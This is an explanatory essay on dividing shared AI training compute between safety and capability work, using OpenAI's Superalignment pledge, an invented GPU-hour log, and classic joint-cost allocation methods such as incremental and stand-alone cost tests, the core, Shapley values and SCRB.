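# Dividing the cost of shared AI training compute between safety and capability work

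## The question and the cost terms it needs

AI developers train and study their models on clusters, which are large groups of specialized chips in data centers, linked by fast networks. In a single week, a company may use the same cluster to train a new model, test whether that model would help someone build a weapon, and answer customers' questions. Because chips are expensive and in short supply, the way a company divides them is fair evidence of its priorities. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies have taken an interest in the share that goes to safety, meaning research and testing intended to keep AI systems from causing harm or slipping out of human control.

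That fraction is easy to calculate when every job has one purpose, but many jobs have two. A training run can make a model better at both writing code and refusing dangerous requests, and there is no identifiable moment when a chip switches from one task to the other. Accountants have faced the same problem in older industries, such as railways that carry freight and passengers over the same track. They have terms for it and have long argued about how much of the answer depends on the records and how much on the person dividing the cost.

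### How a developer uses its chips

Work on a large model starts with pre-training, in which the company adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. A big run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a piece of text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the company follows with post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Some post-training uses examples of good answers, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

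Besides the big training runs, researchers train many small models to compare algorithms, try out datasets or study how a particular fault arises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments like these and not to final training runs. Before a release, staff also test what the finished model can do and what harm it might do.

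Engineers call running a released model on customers' requests inference. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. Classifiers that screen customer traffic for misuse also need chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts three kinds of compute as idle: spare chips kept ready in case others fail, downtime, and new racks that have not started work. The essay, published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that developers regularly publish how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. Its sample disclosure, which is illustrative and does not describe a real company, assigns 19% to serving customers, 4% to misuse classifiers, 64% to capability research and development (work that makes models more capable), 4% to other research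 and development, 7% to idle time, and 2% to customer traffic that later feeds into training.

### Hours, costs and keys

Developers can log all of this in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI, though the term is now also used for competing types of chip. One GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, so a job that reserves 1,000 chips for a day counts as 24,000 GPU-hours, even if the chips are idle for part of the day while data loads. Larsen and Dean propose that each company keep a database that lists every job with its type of work, user, chip type and GPU-hours.

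Chips differ in speed, so a total needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes one, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about two and a half. Converting by memory or rental price would give different ratios. So even the simplest quantity in this subject depends on a convention, though a minor one that a company can state in a line.

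A *direct cost* is incurred for one purpose alone. If a safety team trains a small model solely to find out how deceptive behavior arises, the GPU-hours of that experiment are a direct cost of safety. Charging them to safety requires only an accurate log.

A *dual-purpose run* is a training run or experiment that serves both safety and capability goals. Such runs are a common and awkward case. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition of capability work that laws or voluntary commitments could use. They do not claim that it perfectly identifies which activities will end up improving capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for that.

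Dividing the cost of a dual-purpose run requires an *allocation key*, the rule or ratio for splitting a shared cost among purposes. Housemates who share an electricity bill need one too. They can split the bill equally, by room size, or by the hours each spends at home. All three keys rest on true facts, but they divide the bill differently.

The *safety share* is the compute attributed to safety work divided by a stated total of compute. People who quote a safety share tend to argue about what counts as safety work, but the choice of total can change the share just as easily. The same use of compute in the sample disclosure can give three different shares. If the 4% spent on non-capability research counts as safety work, the share is 4% of all the company's compute, or about 6% of its research and development compute (4 parts in 68). If the misuse classifiers count too, the share is 8% of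 all compute.

"All the company's compute" is also not a settled quantity. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and it is debatable whether the chips they use for this belong in the developer's total. Epoch AI thinks the choice may change its estimates for the two companies by around 10 to 25%.

### Why people want a safety share

The best-known safety share is a promise OpenAI made on July 5, 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

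The pledge was unusually specific but still left a lot open. The 20% was a share of OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, regardless of what the company acquired later. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, so compute spent on those efforts presumably did not count. The company also expected many teams to contribute to the new problem, so the Superalignment team's own budget may have been only part of the 20%.

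In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, after both of its leaders had resigned. The same month Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported, based on about six anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

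According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, which matters more for the accounting than the shortfall does. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 to 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. An allocation of 1 to 2% in the first year breaks the promise under the first two readings but not the third. The refusals and the disbanding make it hard to believe that OpenAI was planning to deliver most of the compute in the final year, but the wording allowed OpenAI to claim that it was.

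Because OpenAI promised 20% of a fixed base, the compute it had "secured to date", the promise became a smaller share of its fleet as the fleet grew. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced the percentage but not the quantity. If the base was roughly the 2023 figure, the promise was about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the fleet two years later. If the base also included chips on order, the promise was larger, perhaps much larger.

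Newer proposals tie the share to model ability. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 19, 2026, ptd (2026) called for developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability, and to raise the fraction as models improve further. For comparison, ptd gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. The 25% is the midpoint of the figures ptd cites for nuclear power, where 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost goes to safety.

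The analogy is only a loose guide to how much AI safety research is needed, and ptd acknowledges that 25% would not be enough. The case for 25% is that companies might accept it, and that a first commitment with a concrete trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones. The analogy also has an accounting problem. Control rods regulate a reactor's output in normal operation and shut it down in an emergency, so any figure for a nuclear plant's safety spending depends on how someone divided the cost of equipment that serves both purposes.

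Other proposals approach the split from the capability side. Larsen and Dean want to move compute away from capability research and toward customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure the capabilities of leading models and adjust minimum compute allocations accordingly. Anthropic has begun to publish figures voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as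 EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Economists have started to model this choice. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks which of the other two should give up compute when safety needs more. In the baseline version, taking compute from customers, and taking more of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic starting assumption. These results depend on the calibration. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how well safety techniques will work, unless safety work also advances capability. Dual-purpose runs do advance both, so they weaken the economic case for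 such a commitment as well as making it harder to account for.

A binding threshold would also change how companies account for their work. A company whose safety share is 10% when the threshold is 25% can do more safety research, or it can find safety purposes in work it was going to do anyway. Westover and Sheffield require any definition to hold up even when companies adjust or reframe their activities to stay outside the capability category. A safety minimum would encourage companies to do the same to get work into the safety category.

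### An invented quarter

The log below is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It covers three months of research compute at an imaginary developer, excluding the chips that serve customers.

| Work | Million GPU-hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40 | Capability |
| One mixed post-training run | 20 | Safety and capability |
| Capability experiments | 20 | Capability |
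| Safety-only experiments | 4 | Safety |
| Pre-release evaluation | 4 | Open to dispute |
| Idle and failed time | 12 | None |
| **Total** | **100** | |

About 46,000 chips reserved around the clock for a quarter supply a hundred million GPU-hours, so this developer is small compared with OpenAI. The proportions are also not estimates for any real developer. Based on Epoch AI's finding about OpenAI in 2024, a real log would probably show more experiments and less pre-training.

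The safety-only experiments are a direct cost of safety. They took 4 million of the 100 million hours, which gives one safety share of 4% without an allocation key. Half of those 4 million hours ran on preemptible capacity, which is compute that a job may use until higher-priority work needs it. The log records these hours as used, but the company may have given up less for them than for hours it had set aside.

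Most of the remaining questions concern three other lines. The largest is the post-training run, which used the same 20 million hours to train the model to be more useful and to behave more safely. Charging the run to capability keeps safety's share at 4%, while charging all of it to safety raises that share to 24%.

Pre-release evaluation uses less compute but is no easier to classify. A test of whether the model would help someone make a pathogen looks like safety work. It may also be a step the company has to complete before it can sell anything, like the crash tests in a carmaker's budget. Counting the 4 million hours as safety work doubles the original safety share from 4% to 8%.

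The company paid for the 12 million idle and failed hours, although they served no purpose. If the accountant keeps them in the total but charges them to no activity, the share is 4%. If the accountant drops them, it is 4 million out of 88 million hours, or 4.5%. Spreading them over the other lines in proportion to use also gives 4.5%, because every line grows by the same factor. To get a different result, the accountant would need another reason for charging them, such as that a crashed run belongs to the team that launched it, or that the company keeps spare chips mainly to protect its pre-training runs.

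Someone could also dispute the two capability lines, since safety researchers cannot study a model that nobody has trained. Even if those 60 million hours all count as capability work, the safety share of this log can range from 2% to 32%, depending on how the other lines are counted.

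## Joint costs and common costs

Safety and capability work at the invented developer share both the cluster and the mixed post-training run, but they share them in different ways.

The cost of the cluster is a *common cost*, which arises when several purposes share a resource and the company can vary each one's use separately. The cost of the mixed run looks more like a *joint cost*, which arises when a single process necessarily yields two or more outputs together. A log can show how many hours of a common resource each purpose took, but it cannot divide the hours of a joint process this way, because every hour contributes to all the outputs.

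### Wool, mutton and coal gas

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill called a cost joint when a producer incurs it for two products together and would have to incur all of it to make either one alone. In one of his examples, heating coal gives off gas and leaves behind coke, a solid fuel. A producer who wants only the gas must still heat the coal, and gets the coke anyway. The cost of the process therefore determines only how much gas and coke must bring in together, while demand determines how much comes from each. If coke piles up unsold, its price falls and the price of gas rises until buyers take all of both.

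Mill listed mutton and wool as joint products too, but only "in a more partial sense". Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* explains why sheep are a weaker case. Imports of foreign wool had led English farmers to breed sheep that put on good meat early, even though the wool suffered. If farmers can change the proportions, the marginal cost of wool is what they would save by producing slightly less wool and the same amount of mutton. The marginal cost of mutton can be found the same way. Marshall thought this was possible for nearly all joint products, except where a process has a worthless by-product that costs nothing to remove.

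Later economists disagreed about how rare fixed proportions are. *Allocation Of Costs Among Products* (1943), by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, reports that T. J. Kreps saw them throughout the chemical industry, while Jacob Viner held that producers can always vary the proportions at least a little. The committee considered proportions fixed for economic purposes wherever changing them costs too much to be worthwhile, even if it is technically possible.

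The committee called products joint when expanding the facilities for one also expands the facilities for the other, though not necessarily at the same rate. Products that share a processing machine are not joint in this sense, because at full capacity making more of one means making less of another. NBER counts joint costs as one kind of common cost. It is less confusing to keep "common" for shared costs that are not joint, as the economist Arthur Pigou did in a long dispute about railways.

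### Are railway costs joint?

Railways charged much more per ton for some goods than for others, even over the same track. In 1891 the American economist Frank Taussig argued that this was not necessarily a sign of monopoly. Most railway costs were fixed, and even most running expenses were "outlay not separate for each item of traffic" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2015). Taussig concluded that carrying copper and carrying coal were joint products, like cotton and cottonseed, and that even competing railways would charge more for one than for the other.

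*Cost and Outputs* (Maloney, 2000) recounts Pigou's objection that a farmer who grows more cotton inevitably gets more seed, whereas a railway can be altered to carry more copper without changing how much coal it carries. Pigou concluded that the railway's costs were common and that the price differences came from monopoly power. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he still called it unwarranted to treat the transport of copper and coal as joint products, but he accepted that return journeys are joint, since a train that goes out also has to come back.

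Taussig's best reply was about spare capacity. The New Haven railway was mainly a passenger line, and it carried freight at low rates when passenger trains left the track free. Charging freight the full passenger rate would have left the track empty at those times. Pigou conceded that joint cost was as good a description as monopoly if equal rates could not fill even the smallest railway that anyone could build. By 1933 Taussig no longer claimed that a large fixed plant with several products always makes costs joint, though he still thought railway costs were joint. Haney (1916), in *Joint Costs with Especial Regard to Railways*, distinguished physical from economic necessity and favored a broad definition that could cover both.

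Pigou's test is more useful for dividing compute because it depends on how the work is done rather than what customers will pay. A busy cluster passes easily because the company can give safety researchers another thousand chips without changing the size of the pre-training run, provided it takes the chips from something else or buys more. Taussig's point still applies to chips that would otherwise sit idle, so the 2 million preemptible hours in the invented log resemble the New Haven's freight.

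Capacity also comes in large units. Maloney gives the example of a flight that costs $45,000 and carries 150 people. The average cost is $300 a seat, but the airline cannot save $300 by flying one seat fewer. Similarly, a developer that builds a data center for its largest training run cannot save the average cost per chip by doing without the last few thousand chips.

### Why proportions matter

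Suppose a sheep costs £100 and always yields one fleece and one carcass. A farmer who wants one more fleece has to spend £100 on another sheep, but a farmer who wants one fewer fleece and the same amount of mutton saves nothing. So neither the fleece nor the carcass has a single marginal cost. NBER concludes that economic theory offers no rational principle for dividing the joint cost of products that come in fixed proportions. The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas later extended this conclusion to cost allocation much more widely.

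With variable proportions, each product has a marginal cost. Write *C(w, m)* for the total cost of producing *w* units of wool and *m* units of mutton. The marginal cost of wool, ∂C/∂w, is the rate at which total cost rises with wool while mutton stays fixed. An obvious way to split the bill is to charge each product its marginal cost times its quantity. The charges cover the bill exactly if

*w* × ∂C/∂w + *m* × ∂C/∂m = *C(w, m)*.

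This holds at every level of output only under constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying both outputs by any positive number *t* also multiplies the cost by *t*, so *C(tw, tm)* = *t* × *C(w, m)*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *t* and setting *t* to 1 gives the equation above, a result known as Euler's theorem.

The table shows three imaginary farms that each produce 3 units of wool and 4 of mutton.

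| Cost function | Returns to scale | Total cost | Marginal cost of wool | Marginal cost of mutton | Sum of charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√(w² + m²) | Constant | 50 | 6 | 8 | 18 + 32 = 50 |
| 20 + 10√(w² + m²) | Increasing | 70 | 6 | 8 | 18 + 32 = 50 |
| 2(w² + m²) | Decreasing | 50 | 12 | 16 | 36 + 64 = 100 |

The second farm has the same marginal costs as the first, plus a fixed cost of 20, perhaps for a barn. Neither product's marginal cost includes any of the barn, so the charges fall 20 short of the total cost. On the third farm, each extra unit costs more than the one before, and the charges add up to twice the total cost. An accountant could scale either set of charges to match the total, but the rule for scaling them does not follow from the marginal costs.

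Model training probably resembles the third farm more than the first, since developers usually need ever more compute for equal improvements in a test score. A more basic problem is that safety scores have no natural unit, as wool has the kilogram. Suppose someone measured the first farm's wool by the square of its weight, so that 3 became 9. The marginal cost per new unit would be 1, and wool's charge would drop from 18 to 9 although nothing on the farm had changed. Whether a training run has constant returns likewise depends on the scales people choose for safety and capability.

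### How accountants split joint costs anyway

Companies with joint products still need a cost for each one, if only to value unsold stock. *An Empirical Study into Joint and By-Product Costing in the U.K* (Slater, 1982) sets out the standard methods. All of them start from the *split-off point*, where the products become separately identifiable. Later costs belong to one product or another, so only the cost up to that point has to be divided between them.

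The *physical-units method* divides the joint cost in proportion to each product's weight, volume or some other common measure. The *sales-value method* divides it in proportion to what each product would sell for at the split-off point. For products that have no buyer at that stage, accountants use *net realizable value*, the final selling price minus the cost of further processing.

Suppose a batch of coal costs £60 to heat. The gas sells for £90 after purification costing £30, and the coke sells for £40 without further processing. Their net realizable values are £60 and £40, so £36 of the joint cost is allocated to gas and £24 to coke. If coke makes up three-quarters of the weight, its share under the physical-units method is £45 instead.

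In Slater's example, three products share a joint cost of £60,000. One of them makes a loss of £9,000 if the cost is divided by physical units and a profit of £7,800 if it is divided by final selling prices. The company's total profit is £30,000 either way. Slater points out that using final selling prices without subtracting later processing costs is crude, because it loads joint costs onto products that need a lot of further work. Net realizable value subtracts those costs but treats all profit as coming from the joint process and none from the later stages. Using selling prices at the split-off point avoids both problems, but it always gives every product the same profit margin, so it cannot show which product is more profitable.

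These methods can also be circular. Jensen (1973), in *The Role of Cost in Pricing Joint Products*, shows that when products are made in fixed proportions, a split of their joint cost is economically justified only if it reflects demand. When a company processes and sells all of both products, it has to work out its best prices before it can find that split, so the split can't help it set those prices.

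Allocating joint costs by sales value requires a price for each product, and safety has none. Customers buy access to a model, and nobody sells its refusals separately. A company could try to estimate how much more customers pay for a model that behaves well, but this would leave out most of the value of refusing to help with a biological weapon, which goes to people who have never been customers. Net realizable value has the same problem because it also requires a final selling price.

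The physical-units method doesn't require a price, but it does require a unit that both outputs share. Training examples and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) are easy to count, but they measure the run's inputs rather than its outputs. Oil refiners valued kerosene by the amount of gasoline they could make from it. NBER considered this the closest of the common accounting methods to the economic ideal for cases where the proportions of the outputs can vary. AI developers can't do the same because they have no process that turns a given amount of safety into a known amount of coding ability.

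### Four kinds of AI work

Pigou's test is whether the company could change one output while holding the other fixed. This is a better way to classify shared compute than by team or project name.

A misuse classifier is the easiest case when it is separate from the main model, because the company can train a better one, run it on fewer requests or switch it off without changing the main model. Its GPU-hours are a direct cost of screening, whether or not screening counts as safety work. They grow with customer traffic but are not a joint cost, because the company can still change the amount of screening at a given level of traffic. A detector that reads the main model's internal signals while the model writes its answer is harder to classify, because the same computation produces both the signals and the customer's answer. Only the small extra step of reading the signals belongs to the detector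 alone.

Interpretability work on a production model tries to explain how the model's internal computations produce its behavior. Researchers can run more experiments on a finished model without changing it, so the compute hours they use are separable from the hours that trained it. If they discover why a model gives up on difficult tasks, however, the same finding may help engineers make it more capable, and researchers cannot choose to learn only the part that helps safety. The experiment would then have a joint output even though its hours are logged separately. A company that classifies the work by its intended purpose will call it a direct cost of safety, while one that looks at how people use the results may not.

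Pre-training is harder because many people can use the finished model without using it up. Maloney describes a similar feature of films, which a studio makes once and can sell to many viewers. If safety researchers need to study a model as capable as the one customers will use, the company has to pay for the same pre-training run whether it wants the model for research, for sale or for both. That fits Mill's strict definition of a joint cost. But if a much smaller model would teach the researchers the same things, the company could change the size of the main run without affecting their work, and the extra compute would belong to capability. The classification depends on how much researchers can learn from small models, which is a disputed scientific question. The model's own safety raises a different problem. A developer can remove text about dangerous pathogens from the training data and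 keep nearly everything else, which changes the mix of outputs for little additional compute.

A mixed-reward reinforcement learning run is the closest parallel to the sheep raised for both wool and mutton. The score combines points for completing a task with points for behaving safely, and each training step adjusts the same model weights based on the total. Engineers can change how much each kind of point counts or include a larger share of dangerous requests among the tasks. Because the proportions can vary, safety in principle has a marginal cost, which is the additional compute needed to raise the safety score slightly while capability stays the same.

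That cost is hard to measure because a finished run gives the company the total cost of only one mix. Repeating the hypothetical run with different settings would use another fifth of the quarter's compute. Smaller runs would use less, but their results may not carry over to the large one. NBER also warned that the cost difference between two very different mixes may have no relation to the incremental cost of either product.

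This run may not even count as joint. Training for longer may improve both safety and capability, as raising more sheep gives more wool and more mutton. But giving safety more weight in the reward may make the model refuse harmless requests, leaving it safer but less useful. By NBER's definition, outputs that move in opposite directions are not joint. The same run can therefore look joint when engineers change its length but not when they change its reward, and a GPU-hour log records only the length.

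## Incremental cost, stand-alone cost and the formulas that choose between them

Some ways of splitting the compute of a mixed training run are easy to object to, though none is obviously correct. Assigning safety work 2 million GPU-hours is too little if leaving it out of the run would save 3 million, and assigning it 10 million is too much if a separate safety run would take only 8 million. Economists have turned both objections into formal tests, which narrow the answer to a range. Choosing a point in that range takes a formula, and every well-known formula lacks some property that people might reasonably want.

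### Faulhaber's test for cross-subsidy

The tests come from the regulation of companies such as telephone monopolies, which sell several services over one network. Customers of one service may complain that their bills are paying for another, an arrangement economists call a cross-subsidy. In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber published an article that defined cross-subsidy in terms of costs. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) described the article as a standard citation for regulators but said people had often misunderstood and misapplied its tests.

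The *incremental cost* of a purpose is what the company would save by dropping that purpose and keeping the others. Its *stand-alone cost* is what the company would pay to pursue that purpose alone. A split is free of cross-subsidy if it charges every purpose, and every group of purposes, at least its incremental cost and at most its stand-alone cost. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, by the country's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses stand-alone cost to identify the service providing a subsidy and incremental cost to identify the one receiving it.

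Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, give separate reasons for the two limits. Towns that share a waterworks will want to leave if they could supply themselves for less, so a voluntary project can't charge any town more than its stand-alone cost. The case for the incremental-cost limit is fairness. If a town pays less than the cost it adds, the others make up the difference, which seems unfair even if the law forces them all to take part. Safety work can't leave a training run if it is charged too much, so only the fairness argument applies to compute. A bad split would mislead readers of a published safety share, who would mistake capability spending for safety spending or the reverse.

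The two limits are really one condition, provided the charges add up exactly to the total cost. Let *N* be the set of all purposes, *S* any group of them, *c(S)* the lowest cost of achieving the purposes in *S*, and *x(S)* the amount charged to that group. The stand-alone test is

*x(S)* ≤ *c(S)*.

Since the charges cover the whole bill, the purposes outside *S* pay *c(N)* − *x(S)*. If *x(S)* is no more than *c(S)*, these other purposes pay at least

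*c(N)* − *c(S)*,

which is their incremental cost. The argument also runs backwards. With only safety and capability to consider, charging safety more than its stand-alone cost is the same mistake as charging capability less than its incremental cost. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* makes the same point about customers: if a supplier earns only a normal profit and some customers pay more than their best alternative would cost, others must be paying less than the cost of serving them.

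### The mixed run

The mixed post-training run in the invented quarter took 20 million GPU-hours. Suppose its safety goal was harmlessness, such as refusing dangerous requests, and its capability goal was helpfulness. Suppose also that the company somehow knew how many GPU-hours two other runs would have taken, one training only for harmlessness and the other only for helpfulness. Both would have started from the same pre-trained model as the real run, and each would have matched the real run on its one goal.

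| Run | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness together | 20 |
| Helpfulness without harmlessness | 17 |
| Harmlessness alone | 8 |

Dropping harmlessness would save 20 − 17 = 3 million hours, and pursuing it alone would take 8 million, so safety should be charged between 3 and 8 million. Capability should be charged the rest, between 12 and 17 million. Two separate runs would take 25 million hours, so the shared run saves 5 million, which is the width of both ranges. Under this test, each purpose is charged at least its incremental cost, and the only open question is how to divide the 5 million hours saved.

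An equal split assigns 10 million hours each to safety and capability. Adding helpfulness to a harmlessness-only run would take 12 million hours, so the accounts would record at least 2 million hours of capability work as safety.

A split by prompts errs in the other direction. If 10% of the training prompts are about harmlessness, it charges safety 2 and capability 18, but the company could have trained an equally helpful model without harmlessness training for 17. Harmlessness took more than 10% of the compute, perhaps because its prompts needed longer answers or more attempts.

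Adding the 4 million hours of safety-only experiments gives a safety share of 7% to 12% for the quarter, a much narrower range than the 4% to 24% possible without the test. The equal split gives 14% and the split by prompts gives 6%. Both are slightly outside the range, so they would misstate what the company spent on safety.

### Three purposes and the core

With three or more purposes, a split can charge each one no more than its stand-alone cost and still charge a pair more than the pair's stand-alone cost. The *core* is the set of splits that charge no purpose, and no group of purposes, more than its stand-alone cost.

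The best-known example comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency that built dams for navigation, flood control and electric power. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* recounts that the 1933 law that created the agency made it responsible for allocating the cost of its dams among their purposes. The split mattered politically because TVA's electricity rates served as a yardstick for the rates of private power companies. Critics alleged that TVA made its power look cheap by charging most of its expenses to navigation and flood control. In 1938 *Time* reported that TVA had assigned power 52% of the $94.1 million it had spent on three dams.

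In a 1942 book on the TVA, J. S. Ransmeier argued that no purpose or group of purposes should bear more than a separate project for it would cost. This is the core condition, which he stated three decades before Faulhaber's article. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, reproduces the book's estimates, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
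| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Suppose TVA had charged navigation 163, flood control 140 and power 109.6. Each charge is below the purpose's stand-alone cost, but the charges for navigation and flood control add up to 303, and a project for just those two would cost 301.6. Adding power to that project costs 111.0, so the charge for power is too low by the same 1.4.

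An allocation can stay in the core with power's charge anywhere from 111.0 to 250.1 (27% to 61% of the total), as long as the other two charges are set accordingly. That range is wide enough for both TVA's critics and its defenders to be right.

The core can also be empty. In an example from Young, any one of three purposes costs 6, any two cost 7, and all three cost 11. Combining all three is worthwhile, since serving two together and one separately would cost 13. But each purpose adds 4 to the cost of the other two, so a fair split would have to charge each at least 4, or 12 in total, and the bill is only 11. Some purpose must therefore pay less than its incremental cost. This happens because two purposes save 5 by sharing, while the third saves only 2 by joining them. Young and colleagues point out that the greater the economies of scale, the less likely the core is to be empty.

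With two purposes, the range is empty only if separate projects would be cheaper than a shared one.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for games in which players cooperate, and in 1962 the economist Martin Shubik suggested that companies use it to divide costs. The formula adds purposes to the project one at a time and charges each for the resulting increase in total cost. Since the order affects the charges, each purpose's final charge, its *Shapley value*, is the average of its charges over all possible orders.

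For the mixed run there are two. If harmlessness comes first it pays 8, and if it comes after helpfulness it pays 3, so its average is 5.5. Helpfulness pays the average of 17 and 12, which is 14.5. In general, the charge to purpose *i* is

*xᵢ* = Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*c(S)* − *c(S without i)*],

where *n* is the number of purposes, *s* is the number in the group *S*, and the sum runs over every group that contains *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which *i* joins exactly when the rest of *S* is already there.

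Shapley showed that this is the only formula that satisfies four requirements, or axioms:

- **Full allocation:** the charges add up to the total cost.
- **Symmetry:** two purposes that affect costs in the same way pay the same.
- **Dummy:** a purpose that never adds any cost pays nothing.
- **Additivity:** dividing two parts of the cost separately and adding the results gives the same charges as dividing the whole at once.

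Additivity means, for instance, that the company gets the same result whether it divides the costs of generating sample answers and updating the model separately or together.

The mixed run shows why only one split meets these requirements. Its cost is 8 if harmlessness is present, plus 17 if helpfulness is present, minus a saving of 5 if both are. The dummy axiom assigns the 8 to harmlessness alone and the 17 to helpfulness alone. Symmetry divides the saving equally, because it depends on both in the same way. Additivity allows these parts to be summed, so harmlessness's share is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. Shapley's proof breaks up any cost function in this way, for any number of purposes. The accounting theorist Callen later used the Shapley value to argue against the view that every joint-cost split is arbitrary.

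The axioms are stronger than they look. Symmetry here requires that a purpose costing 8 and a purpose costing 17 get equal parts of the saving, which goes beyond ruling out favoritism. Additivity is convenient for bookkeeping, but it is hard to see why fairness requires it. Young gives a better argument for the Shapley value, based on incentives. It is the only symmetric way of dividing the full cost under which a purpose's charge never rises when the cost it adds to every combination falls. A safety team that found a cheaper way to train harmlessness could therefore be sure that its charge would not rise.

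The Shapley value is not guaranteed to be in the core. Young and colleagues tested it on a water supply project for 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, which they combined into six groups. Three neighboring groups could supply themselves for 27.26 million Swedish crowns, but their Shapley charges came to 27.69 million. The Shapley split was therefore outside the core, although other splits were in it.

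### Proportion to stand-alone cost

A simpler rule divides the total in proportion to stand-alone costs. For the mixed run these are 8 and 17 million hours, so safety is assigned 20 × 8/25 = 6.4 million hours and capability 13.6 million, each 20% less than its stand-alone cost. The Shapley value instead reduces both by the same number of hours. The two answers differ by 0.9 million hours because the first rule shares the savings in proportion to size and the second shares them equally, and no measurement of the run could settle which way to share them.

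Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in a chapter of Young's book, describe a rule of this kind that Moriarity proposed in 1975 for costs shared by a company's divisions. It never charges a division more than its best alternative would cost, and every division gets part of the saving. It also gives managers a reason to keep looking for cheaper alternatives, since finding one can lower their charge.

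With more than two purposes, the rule can break the lower limit. In Biddle and Steinberg's example, three divisions could get a service alone for $400, $600 and $1,000. If they share it, the common part costs $500 and the divisions spend a further $50, $100 and $750 on their own processing, for a total of $1,400. Under the rule, each division pays 70% of its stand-alone cost, or $280, $420 and $700. The third division therefore pays less than the $750 its own processing costs, and the other two pay $700 between them for a service they could get together for $650.

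Proportional division also gives up additivity, so the result depends on which costs the accountant pools. Suppose the 4 million hours of safety-only experiments are pooled with the mixed run. Safety's stand-alone cost rises to 12 million hours, capability's stays at 17 million, and the total becomes 24 million. Safety's share is now 24 × 12/29, or about 9.9 million. Subtracting the 4 million for the experiments leaves 5.9 million for its part in the mixed run instead of 6.4 million, even though the run itself hasn't changed. The Shapley value gives 5.5 million either way.

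That is a practical weakness, because a company with many direct costs could slightly lower its reported safety share just by redrawing the boundary of the shared pool.

### Separable costs–remaining benefits

TVA at first said it relied on judgment, not on any one mathematical formula. But according to Ransmeier, whom Young quotes, it used a formula and then rounded the results. The rounding was slight, at least in 1945, when the calculation for 16 dams gave navigation, flood control and power 30.16%, 29.53% and 40.31% of the joint costs, and TVA charged them 30%, 30% and 40%.

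TVA's formula was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economics professor at the University of Wisconsin. Engineers refined it into the *separable costs–remaining benefits* method, or SCRB. A separable cost is simply an incremental cost by another name. The method works as follows:

1. Charge each purpose its separable cost.
2. Take the purpose's stand-alone cost, or the benefit it provides if that is smaller, and subtract the separable cost. The result is the purpose's remaining benefit.
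3. Divide the rest of the bill in proportion to the remaining benefits.

In the TVA figures, the separable costs are 45.2 for navigation, 33.8 for flood control and 111.0 for power. They total about 190 of the 412.6, leaving 222.6 to divide. If each purpose is worth at least its stand-alone cost, the remaining benefits are 118.3, 107.1 and 139.1. Each purpose's share is its separable cost plus about 61% of its remaining benefit, which comes to 196.0 for power.

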